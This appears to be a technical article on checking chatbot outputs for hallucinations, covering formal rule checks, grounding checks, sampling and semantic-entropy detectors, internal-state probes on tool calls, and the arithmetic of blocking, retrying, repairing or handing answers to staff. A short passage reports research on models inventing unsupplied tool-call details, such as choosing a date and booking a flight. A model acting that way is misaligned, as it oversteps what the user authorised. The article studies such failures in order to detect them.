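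A seven-second delay is long for a chat, and with the store of 15 filings, one check in 20 took more than 43 seconds with the default model and almost nine minutes or longer with GPT-5. OpenAI has released several newer models since, so accuracy may now be higher and delays shorter. The test also used statements written for it, so a real assistant's errors may be harder or easier to detect.

### Rules in formal logic

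Airlines and banks answer many questions by applying rules, such as those on who can get a refund or who qualifies for a loan. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks translate such rules into formal logic and test whether an answer follows from them. *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates this with an invented airline. A passenger at the airport wants to correct a misspelled surname, and the assistant answers that passengers can change names at any time, even in person. The check returns "invalid", identifies the rule that the answer broke, and suggests that the passenger would have to make the request by email.

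The method has a preparation stage and a checking stage. During preparation, a language model extracts variables and rules from the policy document. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) uses a mortgage policy as an example, with variables such as the down payment and the credit score. People at the bank can then inspect, test and correct the extracted variables and rules.

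Suppose the bank's document contains this invented rule: "Applicants with a credit score of at least 700 and a down payment of at least 20% qualify for a conventional mortgage." In logic it becomes

(creditScore ≥ 700 and downPayment ≥ 0.20) ⇒ qualifies

where the arrow means "if … then". In the checking stage, language models translate each customer's question and the assistant's answer into premises (what the customer's situation is) and a conclusion (what the answer claims).

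| The assistant's answer | Premises | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a score of 720 and 25% down, you qualify. | creditScore = 720, downPayment = 0.25 | qualifies | Valid |
| With a score of 720 and 25% down, you do not qualify. | creditScore = 720, downPayment = 0.25 | not qualifies | Invalid |
| With a score of 720, you qualify. | creditScore = 720 | qualifies | Satisfiable |

A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions, produces the verdict. It looks for values that fit the rules and the premises but make the conclusion false. If there are none, the conclusion must be true and the verdict is valid. If no values that fit make the conclusion true, the verdict is invalid. If both kinds exist, the verdict is satisfiable, meaning that whether the conclusion is true depends on something the answer left out. The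 solver then returns one example of each kind, here perhaps a down payment of 25% and one of 10%. Other verdicts cover premises that contradict the rules and text that the models cannot translate reliably.

When the solver returns a verdict of valid, that is a proof, given the logic it receives. But language models write that logic, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the translation of questions and answers may contain errors.

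The document can also be mistranslated. The bank presumably means that only applicants who meet both conditions qualify, but the rule above doesn't cover anyone else. If the assistant told an applicant with a score of 600 that they qualified, the verdict would be satisfiable, not invalid. The bank would need a second rule to exclude applicants who don't meet both conditions.

An error in translating the conversation can do more harm. Suppose a customer offers 15% down and the assistant wrongly says that they qualify. If the models write the premise as downPayment = 15 instead of 0.15, the value is above 0.20, and with a credit score of 720 the solver proves that the customer qualifies. For this reason, AWS tells customers to state the unit in each variable's description, and it calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

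To catch such errors, the service has several language models translate the same text and uses the solver to test whether the translations mean the same thing. If too few agree, it reports that the translation is ambiguous. This should catch an error by one model, but it may miss one that all the models make because the variable's description is misleading.

A rule check suits the couple's fare change well. The rule would be totalFee = 75 × payingPassengers × legs, and the solver would reject €150. It would accept the correct €300 only if the models classified the baby as a non-paying passenger.

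### What the proofs depend on

An and colleagues, who built the service, describe a case where the solver found something that two LLM judges missed. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can buy credits for 60 cents each, and each credit is worth a dollar towards admission, but anyone who uses them gets a discount of only 25%. A chatbot says that a senior with $35.40 does not have enough to get in.

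The chatbot's answer seems right only if the visitor uses no credits, which makes the price $35.75. With 15 credits, bought for $9, the price falls to $35.34. The admission fee rises to $38.125, but the visitor pays only $23.125 of it in cash, so they spend $32.125 before tax, including the credits. The solver found this option and returned satisfiable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both considered using credits, dismissed the idea without calculating the price and approved the chatbot's answer.

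The result still depends on how the models translated "final expense", the amount the park's policy taxes. They took it to mean what the visitor actually spends, and a solver cannot determine whether the park meant this. If the park instead taxes the full admission fee of $38.125, the route with credits costs $35.94 and the chatbot is right.

For a larger test, the team took questions with known answers about written policies and altered many of the answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. This gave 563 question-answer pairs, 377 of them valid. The team ran each pair three times, using the automatic translations of the policies without human corrections.

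The team defines "soundness" as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. The service scored 99.4%, with 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. But this definition counts every refusal as safe, so a check that never approved anything would score 100%. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. In the terms used for other guardrails, it flagged 98% of the bad answers and 85% of the good ones. Of the answers it approved, 94.4% were valid.

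Much of this caution comes from requiring three translations to agree. With a single translation, the service approved 28.0% of the valid answers and made 27 wrong approvals instead of 10.

The team argues that the trade-off is right for regulated businesses, where a wrong approval does far more harm than sending a good answer to a person or back to the model. That is reasonable for a bank with staff to review the flagged answers. An airline that applied the unrefined check to every chat would send most of its correct answers for further review, after an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds. The flagged answers include those that were merely satisfiable or hard to translate, so an airline that blocked only "invalid" answers would get fewer false alarms but let more errors through.

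In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, it helped to have people correct the automatically translated rules. Before the corrections, the service approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of the 18 that were not valid. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. The corrections took several person-hours and were made without using about a third of the test cases. In one error, the translation had produced two contradictory rules about passengers who did not board a flight that operated. An early passage in the policy denies these passengers a refund, but a later one makes exceptions, for example for those whom the airline refused to board. Another passage leaves it unclear whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can have a refund, and only Ryanair can settle that.

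*A Neurosymbolic Approach* is Amazon's account of its own product, but outside work also identifies translation as a weakness. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes translation by language models as critically dependent on the prompting strategy, while the logical step is deterministic.

A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may find this valid. The service lists the parts of a text that it could not translate, but it never blocks an answer by itself, so developers have to decide what to do with those parts.

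### Outdated sources

If the airline's search returns last year's page, a grounding check that works properly will pass the old change fee of €50 and flag the correct fee of €75, which the page does not support. An outdated source can make a workflow with a grounding check less accurate than one without.

Searching the whole document store again may not help. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if at least one document supports it, so if the store holds both last year's page and the current one, claims of €50 and €75 both pass.

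Formal rules can go out of date in the same way. AWS lets a customer fix a numbered version of the rules for live use, so edits to the draft do not affect the running guardrail. This prevents accidental changes, but somebody has to publish a new version whenever the fee changes. Until then, the solver will still prove the old €50 fee valid and the new €75 fee invalid.

The airline can fix this by removing old pages from the store, rejecting any page past its expiry date, or having the software read the fee from the same database that charges the customer. Comparing the output with that database would catch the €50 figure whatever the retrieved page contained.

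### True statements that the source does not contain

Checking an answer against documents can reject a true statement. For example, a customer who moves a flight from Madrid to London asks when it lands. The assistant gives the time from the booking and adds that London is an hour behind Madrid, which is true but isn't in the booking or the policy page. Amazon's documentation treats any new information in an answer as ungrounded, and the answer would also fail under Lynx's instructions.

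Whether flagging a true statement that has no source is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the check. A law firm may want to flag every unsourced statement, true or not, because a lawyer has to be able to cite a source for it. When the airline's check flags a true statement, the customer only loses a useful remark, or the whole reply if the software blocks it.

Many checks give the same label to claims that the source contradicts and claims that it does not mention. Tang and colleagues merged the two categories because contradictions were rare in their data. OpenAI's check can report which kind it found if the developer turns on detailed output. A rule check labels a conclusion invalid if the rules contradict it. If the rules leave the conclusion open, the check labels it satisfiable or reports no translation.

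With separate labels, the airline could block contradictions and search more widely for evidence on the rest. That search might find support for the time difference in a travel guide elsewhere in the store. But a wider search also brings in more irrelevant text, which OpenAI blames for the loss of accuracy with larger stores. If no document covers the statement, the check can report only that support is missing, not whether the statement is true.

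## Output checks based on the model's own uncertainty

Suppose a customer asks when the last metro leaves the airport, and none of the airline's documents gives the time. The model answers from its training, and a grounding check can show only that the documents don't support the answer. Other checks look for signs that the model was uncertain. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Another is to examine the probabilities and other numbers the model computes as it writes. Both methods assume that a model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

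### Asking the same question several times

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced an early sampling check in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that facts a model has learned will stay the same from one answer to the next, while invented details will vary. The version with an LLM judge has four steps.

1. The model writes its main answer at temperature zero.
2. The model answers the same prompt N more times at a temperature of 1, which lets the details vary. The team used N = 20.
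3. For every sentence in the main answer, the judge says whether each of the N samples supports it.
4. The software scores each "yes" as 0, each "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averages the scores.

The score for sentence i is therefore

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

where xᵢₙ is the score of sentence i against sample n. If 15 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence and the other five do, its score is 0.75.

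SelfCheckGPT tested its method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method separated accurate sentences from inaccurate ones better than GPT-3's own word probabilities did, but it required a lot of computation. The average biography had eight sentences, so checking one meant generating 20 more biographies and making about 160 calls to the judge.

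### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sorted the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagreed. Two answers go into the same group if, given the question, each entails the other. The entropy is then

SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

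where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. This is the simpler of the team's two versions, and it needs only the text of the answers. The other version weights answers by the probability that the model gave them, and performed about equally well.

In an invented example, the airline's software asks about the last metro ten times and gets three different meanings.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
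|---|---|---|---|
| The last metro leaves at 1:30 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| The last metro leaves at 2:00 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The last metro leaves at midnight | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. With a threshold of 0.7, the check would flag this question even if 1:30 were correct, because entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, not which is right.

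The sorting can also wrongly separate answers that are both true. Asked when a television service had launched, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software put these answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. The team tested open models such as LLaMA 2 and withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors when given them.

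### NVIDIA's test on false-premise questions

NVIDIA based the hallucination check in its NeMo Guardrails toolkit on SelfCheckGPT. In June 2023 the company tested it mostly on questions with a false premise, such as one about the capital of the moon. The model text-davinci-003 recognised none of the questions as unanswerable by itself, but with the check the system intercepted 70%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the check raised the share intercepted from 65% to 90%.

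The check therefore stopped about 70% of what each model let through (25 of the remaining 35 points for gpt-3.5-turbo). The test used only unanswerable questions, where every block counts as a success, so it doesn't measure how often the check blocks good answers. NVIDIA would have had to add answerable questions to measure that.

### Newer ways to score the samples

Researchers have since found better ways to use the same samples. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 methods at the bank BNY, using seven sets of questions and four models, including GPT-5.4. Some of the newer methods replace the all-or-nothing groups with a measure of how similar each pair of answers is. Others add the probabilities that the model gave to its words. CoCoA, a method from 2025, does both:

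U = u × (1/N) Σₙ (1 − sₙ)

Here u increases as the probability of the main answer decreases, and sₙ is the similarity in meaning between the main answer and sample n. Pawar and colleagues also trained a classifier called Stacked to combine many such signals.

On GPT-5.4, the original semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the question set. The best method for each set reached 0.67 to 0.81, but no single method was best on every set. Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 model and question set pairings, and was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. It needs labelled examples from the task it will check, so the airline would first have to mark some of its own answers as good or bad.

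Answers can disagree and still all be correct. For example, the accepted answers to one question about how many people sit on a criminal jury include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A check that flags disagreement would stop correct answers to questions like this.

Repeated sampling may not be worth the extra computation. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a single answer are, outperformed semantic entropy with five samples on all four models (AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.59 to 0.66).

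### Reading a model's internals during a tool call

A language model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token at each of its layers. It also computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. A detector can use these numbers to score a tool call before it runs, without waiting for more samples. In Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering.

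Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon trained a small classifier for each of three open models to detect wrong tool calls (*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, 2026). Each classifier uses the model's last-layer hidden states at the function name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. The calls were to calculators for things such as loans and body mass index, and a call counted as wrong if it differed from the dataset's reference call. For comparison, they also ran each request three times and checked whether the calls agreed.

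| Model | Classifier: precision / recall | Three runs: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% / 53% | 100% / 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% / 61% | 100% / 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 34% / 62% | 99% / 45% |

Healy and colleagues conclude that the classifier has higher recall than repeated runs, but their figures for the classifier are averages over correct and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the classifier had higher recall only for Qwen-7B. Even this comparison is rough, because the reported accuracies imply that, for two of the models, the two methods were tested on sets with different shares of wrong calls. The classifier's clear advantage is speed, since it needs no extra runs.

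Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, used attention weights instead of training a classifier. The method has four steps.

1. For each layer, the software treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as the strength of the links between them.
2. It computes the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the link strengths and D the total strength of the links at each token.
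3. From L and the hidden states, it calculates four measures. One of them, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, shows how well connected the network is. Another, called smoothness, is high when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states.
4. It flags the call if a chosen measure, or a combination of measures from different layers, crosses a threshold.

On 1,000 finance calls by Llama 3.1 8B, a combination of three measures caught 528 of the 613 wrong calls (86.1% recall) with 81.0% precision. The precision is this high in large part because so many calls were wrong; flagging every call would have given 61.3%. The figures imply that the method also flagged about 124 of the 387 correct calls, a false-positive rate of 32%.

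Noël also describes a single smoothness measure as a near-perfect detector because it caught 213 of 217 wrong calls on general topics. But it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, so its precision was 23.6%. Flagging every call would have given 21.7% precision and perfect recall, so the measure was hardly better than no detector. The method worked much better on Mistral 7B, where five measures together caught 170 of 207 wrong calls and flagged about 14% of the correct ones.

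Noël calls the method training-free, but setting the thresholds takes 50 to 100 labelled calls. An airline would have to set them again if it changed its model or made large changes to its tools.

These detectors need access to the model's internals, but an airline that buys access to a commercial model normally gets only the text and sometimes a few probabilities. For GPT-5.4, for example, OpenAI's interface gave Pawar and colleagues the probability of only one candidate per token. The detectors were also tested mostly on small open models, with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and the results may not hold for the much larger models that businesses use.

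### Errors without uncertainty

All of these checks can miss an error that the model makes with confidence. If the airline's search returns last year's policy page, the model may well answer €50 ten times out of ten. The entropy is then 0, and the wrong fee passes. CoCoA would pass it too, because its second factor is 0 when every sample matches the main answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

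*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, defined as wrong answers whose meaning was repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where guessing would give 0.5. This follows almost from the definition, because every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, while some correct answers vary and so have higher entropy.

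Classifiers that use hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors, but they kept much of their accuracy. When Tan's team trained and tested them on the same kind of questions, their AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. The hidden states evidently contain some information about self-consistent errors even though the model's answers don't change.

Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. On science and trivia questions, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that pattern continues, sampling checks will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

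Estimates of how often models repeat the same error across samples vary widely. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. The upper figure is probably too high, because the software grouped answers by a general measure of similarity, which can put two answers together when they differ only in a date or an amount. On the question set that produced that figure, semantic entropy was no better than guessing for GPT-5.4, while a method that used graded similarity reached 0.750, so samples in the same group must have differed.

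When all the samples fell into one group, word probabilities still made 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the question set, look more certain than a typical correct one. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of hallucinations came with high certainty even on questions whose answers the models had learned. It also found many correct answers with low certainty, so a stricter threshold would also block more correct answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give nearly uniform answers even when they are uncertain, and proposes further training to make the samples more varied.

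A second model can help, because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the answer and trained a classifier on that model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier trained on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.874 for one trained on Llama 3.1 70B's. Combining the two gave 0.879. Like grounding probes, a classifier that uses only the second model's hidden states can check answers from a commercial model. But if both models read last year's page, they may both accept its €50 figure.

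Tool calls can also be confidently wrong because the model fills in details the user never gave. If a customer writes only "I want to fly to Sydney", a model may choose a plausible date and book the flight. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied such calls at Samsung. A simulated user revealed a request bit by bit, while software recorded which details the user had supplied. The software counted any tool-call argument the user had not supplied as a hallucination.

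The models often gave invented arguments a probability above 80%, and repeated samples tended to mean the same thing. With Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.639 on the main test and 0.460 on a separate collection of tools.

The researchers' own detector is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the model and identifies the unsupported argument, such as the date. It had an AUROC of 0.966 on the main test and 0.925 on the other tools. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 38.7% of the invented arguments on the main test.

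A separate model that the team trained to judge the text of the conversation and the call did nearly as well, scoring 0.915 and 0.884 without access to the first model's internals. The conversation is the source document here, so a check can look for the date in the customer's messages regardless of how confident the model was. Neither detector was reliable everywhere. With a different model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, both scored above 0.90 on the main test but only about 0.64 on the other tools.

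## What reaches the user after a check fires

Suppose the airline sends a standard reply whenever its check flags an answer. Three numbers then determine what customers receive: the share of answers that were wrong to begin with (h), the check's recall (r) and its false-positive rate (f).

A wrong answer gets through if the check misses it, which happens to a share h(1 − r) of all answers. A good answer gets through if the check does not flag it, which happens to a share (1 − h)(1 − f). The error rate among delivered answers is therefore

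h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

If 10% of answers are wrong (h), and the check stops 75% of wrong answers (r) and 10% of good ones (f), then 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and 900 are good. The check stops 75 of the wrong ones and 90 of the good ones, so customers receive 835 answers, of which 25 (3.0%) are wrong. The software withholds 16.5% of all answers, and more than half of those are good.

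The airline could truthfully report that its error rate had fallen from 10% to 3%. But the number of correct answers also fell, from 900 to 810, because a check that only withholds answers can't add correct ones. The check withheld 90 correct answers and 75 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as losing a correct one (90 ÷ 75).

Discarding outputs that fail a check can do more harm than good when success means completing a task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used published results from an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs in one attempt. Discarding the attempted fixes that a language model scored below 0.5 lowered that share to 25.1%.

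The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The check multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is 0.28 in the example. If r equals f, the factor is 1, and the check leaves the error rate unchanged however many answers it blocks.

### When errors are rare

OpenAI tested its default hallucination check on a set of statements, half of which were bad. At 80% recall, precision was 80.6%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 19%.

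A real assistant should be wrong much less than half the time. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 1,000 answers at different error rates.

| Wrong before the check | Wrong answers stopped | Good answers stopped | Precision | Wrong among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 96 | 81% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 80 | 173 | 32% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 40 | 183 | 18% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 8 | 191 | 4% | 0.2% |

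At an error rate of 1%, the check would withhold about 24 good answers for every wrong one. That might be acceptable in a hospital with staff to review the withheld answers, but probably not in an airline's chat service.

The table assumes that recall stays the same as errors become rarer, but a better model may make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using a benchmark's original tests as the check and a larger test set to identify the wrong programs. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

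Checks that give a score are easier to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers to maths problems from the stronger model than from the weaker one. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. The airline should therefore measure its check again, and perhaps reset the threshold, each time it changes models.

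### Several checks at once

An airline might run separate checks for topic, grounding, uncertainty, personal data and company policy. False alarms add up across checks, as they do across the claims in an answer. If each check wrongly flags 10% of good answers, independently of the others, the five together wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of them.

The combined false-positive rate would be lower if the checks tended to flag the same answers, and could reach 50% if they never did. To keep it at 10%, five independent checks would each need a rate of about 2%.

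If all five checks look for the same kind of error, the software can instead flag an answer only when at least three of them fire. If their false alarms are independent, this rule would flag only 0.9% of good answers. It wouldn't work for the five checks above because they look for different errors, and a reply that leaks personal data may still be grounded.

Voting also works less well when the checks miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, eight LLM judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, and on average a judge accepted about half of them. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% expected if the judges had erred independently.

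A majority vote of nine judge calls accepted slightly more of these wrong answers than a single call did (53.4% against 50.7%). But on graduate-level science questions, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. An airline would have to test extra judge calls on a sample of its own answers to find out which pattern applies.

### Retrying until an answer passes

Instead of sending a standard reply, the software can ask the model again and deliver the first answer that passes. Suppose that every attempt has the same 10% chance of being wrong, independently of earlier attempts. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and s the probability that it passes at all. Iyengar shows that the probability of delivering a correct answer within N attempts is

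(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing answers that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The second is the probability that at least one attempt passes, which rises with N. With the check from the first example, a is 0.81 and s is 0.835, so a/s is 97.0%. Going from one attempt to three raises the share of questions that get an answer from 83.5% to 99.6%, but 3.0% of the delivered answers are wrong in both cases.

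The limit also gives a way to compare checkers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's original accuracy, here 97% − 90% = 7 points. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Gains were larger on maths and logic puzzles than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The checkers had no documents to consult, so a grounding check may do better on facts.

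Retries make a stricter check practical, because a false alarm can now trigger another attempt instead of leaving the question unanswered. If the airline moved the threshold so that recall rose to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, one attempt would leave 27% of questions unanswered. Allowing three attempts would reduce that to 2%, and 1.4% of the delivered answers would be wrong.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments by two models give it full marks. The rule is strict because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search, whereas a wrongly rejected one only prolongs it. In an audit, adding the second model's eight judgments to the first model's eight cut the share of invalid proofs accepted from 4.5% to 1.1%. Stricter voting still has limits, since two invalid proofs got full marks in all 24 judgments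 from three versions of the model.

Retries can make an answer worse if the check raises the same false alarm every time. A grounding check that used last year's policy page as its source would keep rejecting the correct €75 fee until the model wrote the outdated €50.

### Retries on harder questions

Real questions vary in difficulty, and hard ones are more likely to reach a second attempt. In an invented example, 8,000 of 10,000 questions are easy, with a 2% chance of a wrong answer on each attempt, and 2,000 are hard, with a 42% chance. The average error rate is still 10%, and the check again has 75% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

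| Attempt | Questions tried | Answers delivered | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 8,350 | 250 | 3% |
| Second | 1,650 | 1,270 | 83 | 7% |
| Third | 380 | 265 | 30 | 11% |

Hard questions make up 20% of first attempts but 73% of third attempts. The check works as well on third attempts as on first attempts, but it receives more wrong answers for every correct one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They used a benchmark's standard tests as the check, and a larger hidden set of tests to identify which of the passing programs were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The standard tests rejected 75% of wrong programs and no correct ones. Given these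 figures, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt would be wrong, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program is as harmful as accepting a correct one is useful, the third attempt does more harm than good.

The team also measured the best number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning the model was better left unused. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

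In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three mathematicians marked 300 solutions that an automatic check had accepted. They rejected 28% of the solutions that the model had produced within two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. The check compared only the final answer with a reference, so many of the rejected solutions were probably lucky guesses with unsound working. Two language models marked solutions from the same three groups and rejected at most 24% in any group. An airline that used an LLM judge to audit its retries might likewise underestimate how many faulty responses pass its check.

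Repeated attempts also produce fewer correct answers than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B solves problems from one maths benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Repairing the answer

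A retry can also include a note on what was wrong. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives two versions of this note, one with only a general warning that the model's output contains hallucinations and one with a list of the exact words at fault.

The prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) lists the flagged claims and tells the model to correct those that contradict the source, keep those that the source directly supports, and remove those that can't be verified. It also tells the model to add no new facts and to change the rest of the text as little as possible. The option to keep a flagged claim matters because many flags are false alarms.

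Specific feedback can lower the chance that the next attempt is wrong, which blind retries cannot do. If the assistant quotes the couple with the baby €150, a note that infants travel free and that the fee applies per passenger and per leg gives the model everything it needs to reach €300. The model may just guess again if the note is only "unsupported".

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared three ways to repair 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The system split each answer into claims, then deleted each unsupported claim, replaced it with source text, or had a model rewrite it. If no replacement or rewrite passed a further check, the system deleted the claim.

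| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to have unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace or delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, replace or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The last column gives the verdicts of one LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their percentages differed widely. For rewriting, one gave 65% and the other 98%. All three judges found unsupported content in more than 90% of the unrepaired answers, while human annotators found it in 81%, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

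Deletion removed the most unsupported content, but it can also remove the point of the answer. If the software deletes the false sentence "The change will cost €150", the couple get a reply with no price. Replacement can change the subject. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu.

The claim checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked clean.

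Repair can also introduce new errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against the guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that the checker rejected. The researchers audited all 606 claims rejected on the first pass and found that only 284 were real hallucinations, while 235 were clear mistakes by the checker. Most of the others contradicted the retrieved guideline but agreed with another source or another version of the guidelines.

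After the rewriting, the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were wrong. The correction step had introduced 17 of the 49 errors.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, to 1.7%. That seems too favourable, because the 49 errors include only claims that the checker rejected. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdict, and the results implied that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

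### Handing over to a person

The software can also pass flagged answers to staff. Cleanlab's *Preventing AI Mistakes in Production*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes a system in which experts review blocked answers and write correct ones, which the software stores for reuse. This saves work on common questions, but someone has to update the stored answers when facts such as fees change.

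The next table compares the options for 10,000 questions, with h = 10%, r = 75% and f = 10% throughout. It assumes that staff correct every wrong answer they receive and approve every good one.

| What follows a flag | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Standard reply | 8,100 | 250 | 1,650 |
| Up to two retries, questions equally hard | 9,657 | 298 | 45 |
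| Up to two retries, easy and hard questions | 9,522 | 363 | 115 |
| Handover to staff | 9,750 | 250 | 0 |

Even staff who make no mistakes would leave 250 wrong answers, because they never see the ones the check missed. Only a check with higher recall or a model that makes fewer errors could reduce that number.

Staff would have to review 1,650 answers, 900 of which were good. At four minutes each, that is 110 hours of work. An airline could reduce the load by retrying once and sending staff only the answers that fail twice. That would leave about 270 answers if all questions were equally hard, or 380 with the mix of easy and hard ones. But the second attempts would let through some wrong answers that staff would have caught.

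### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a check returns no verdict, for instance because its model is unavailable. The check fails open if the software then lets the answer through, and fails closed if the software withholds it.

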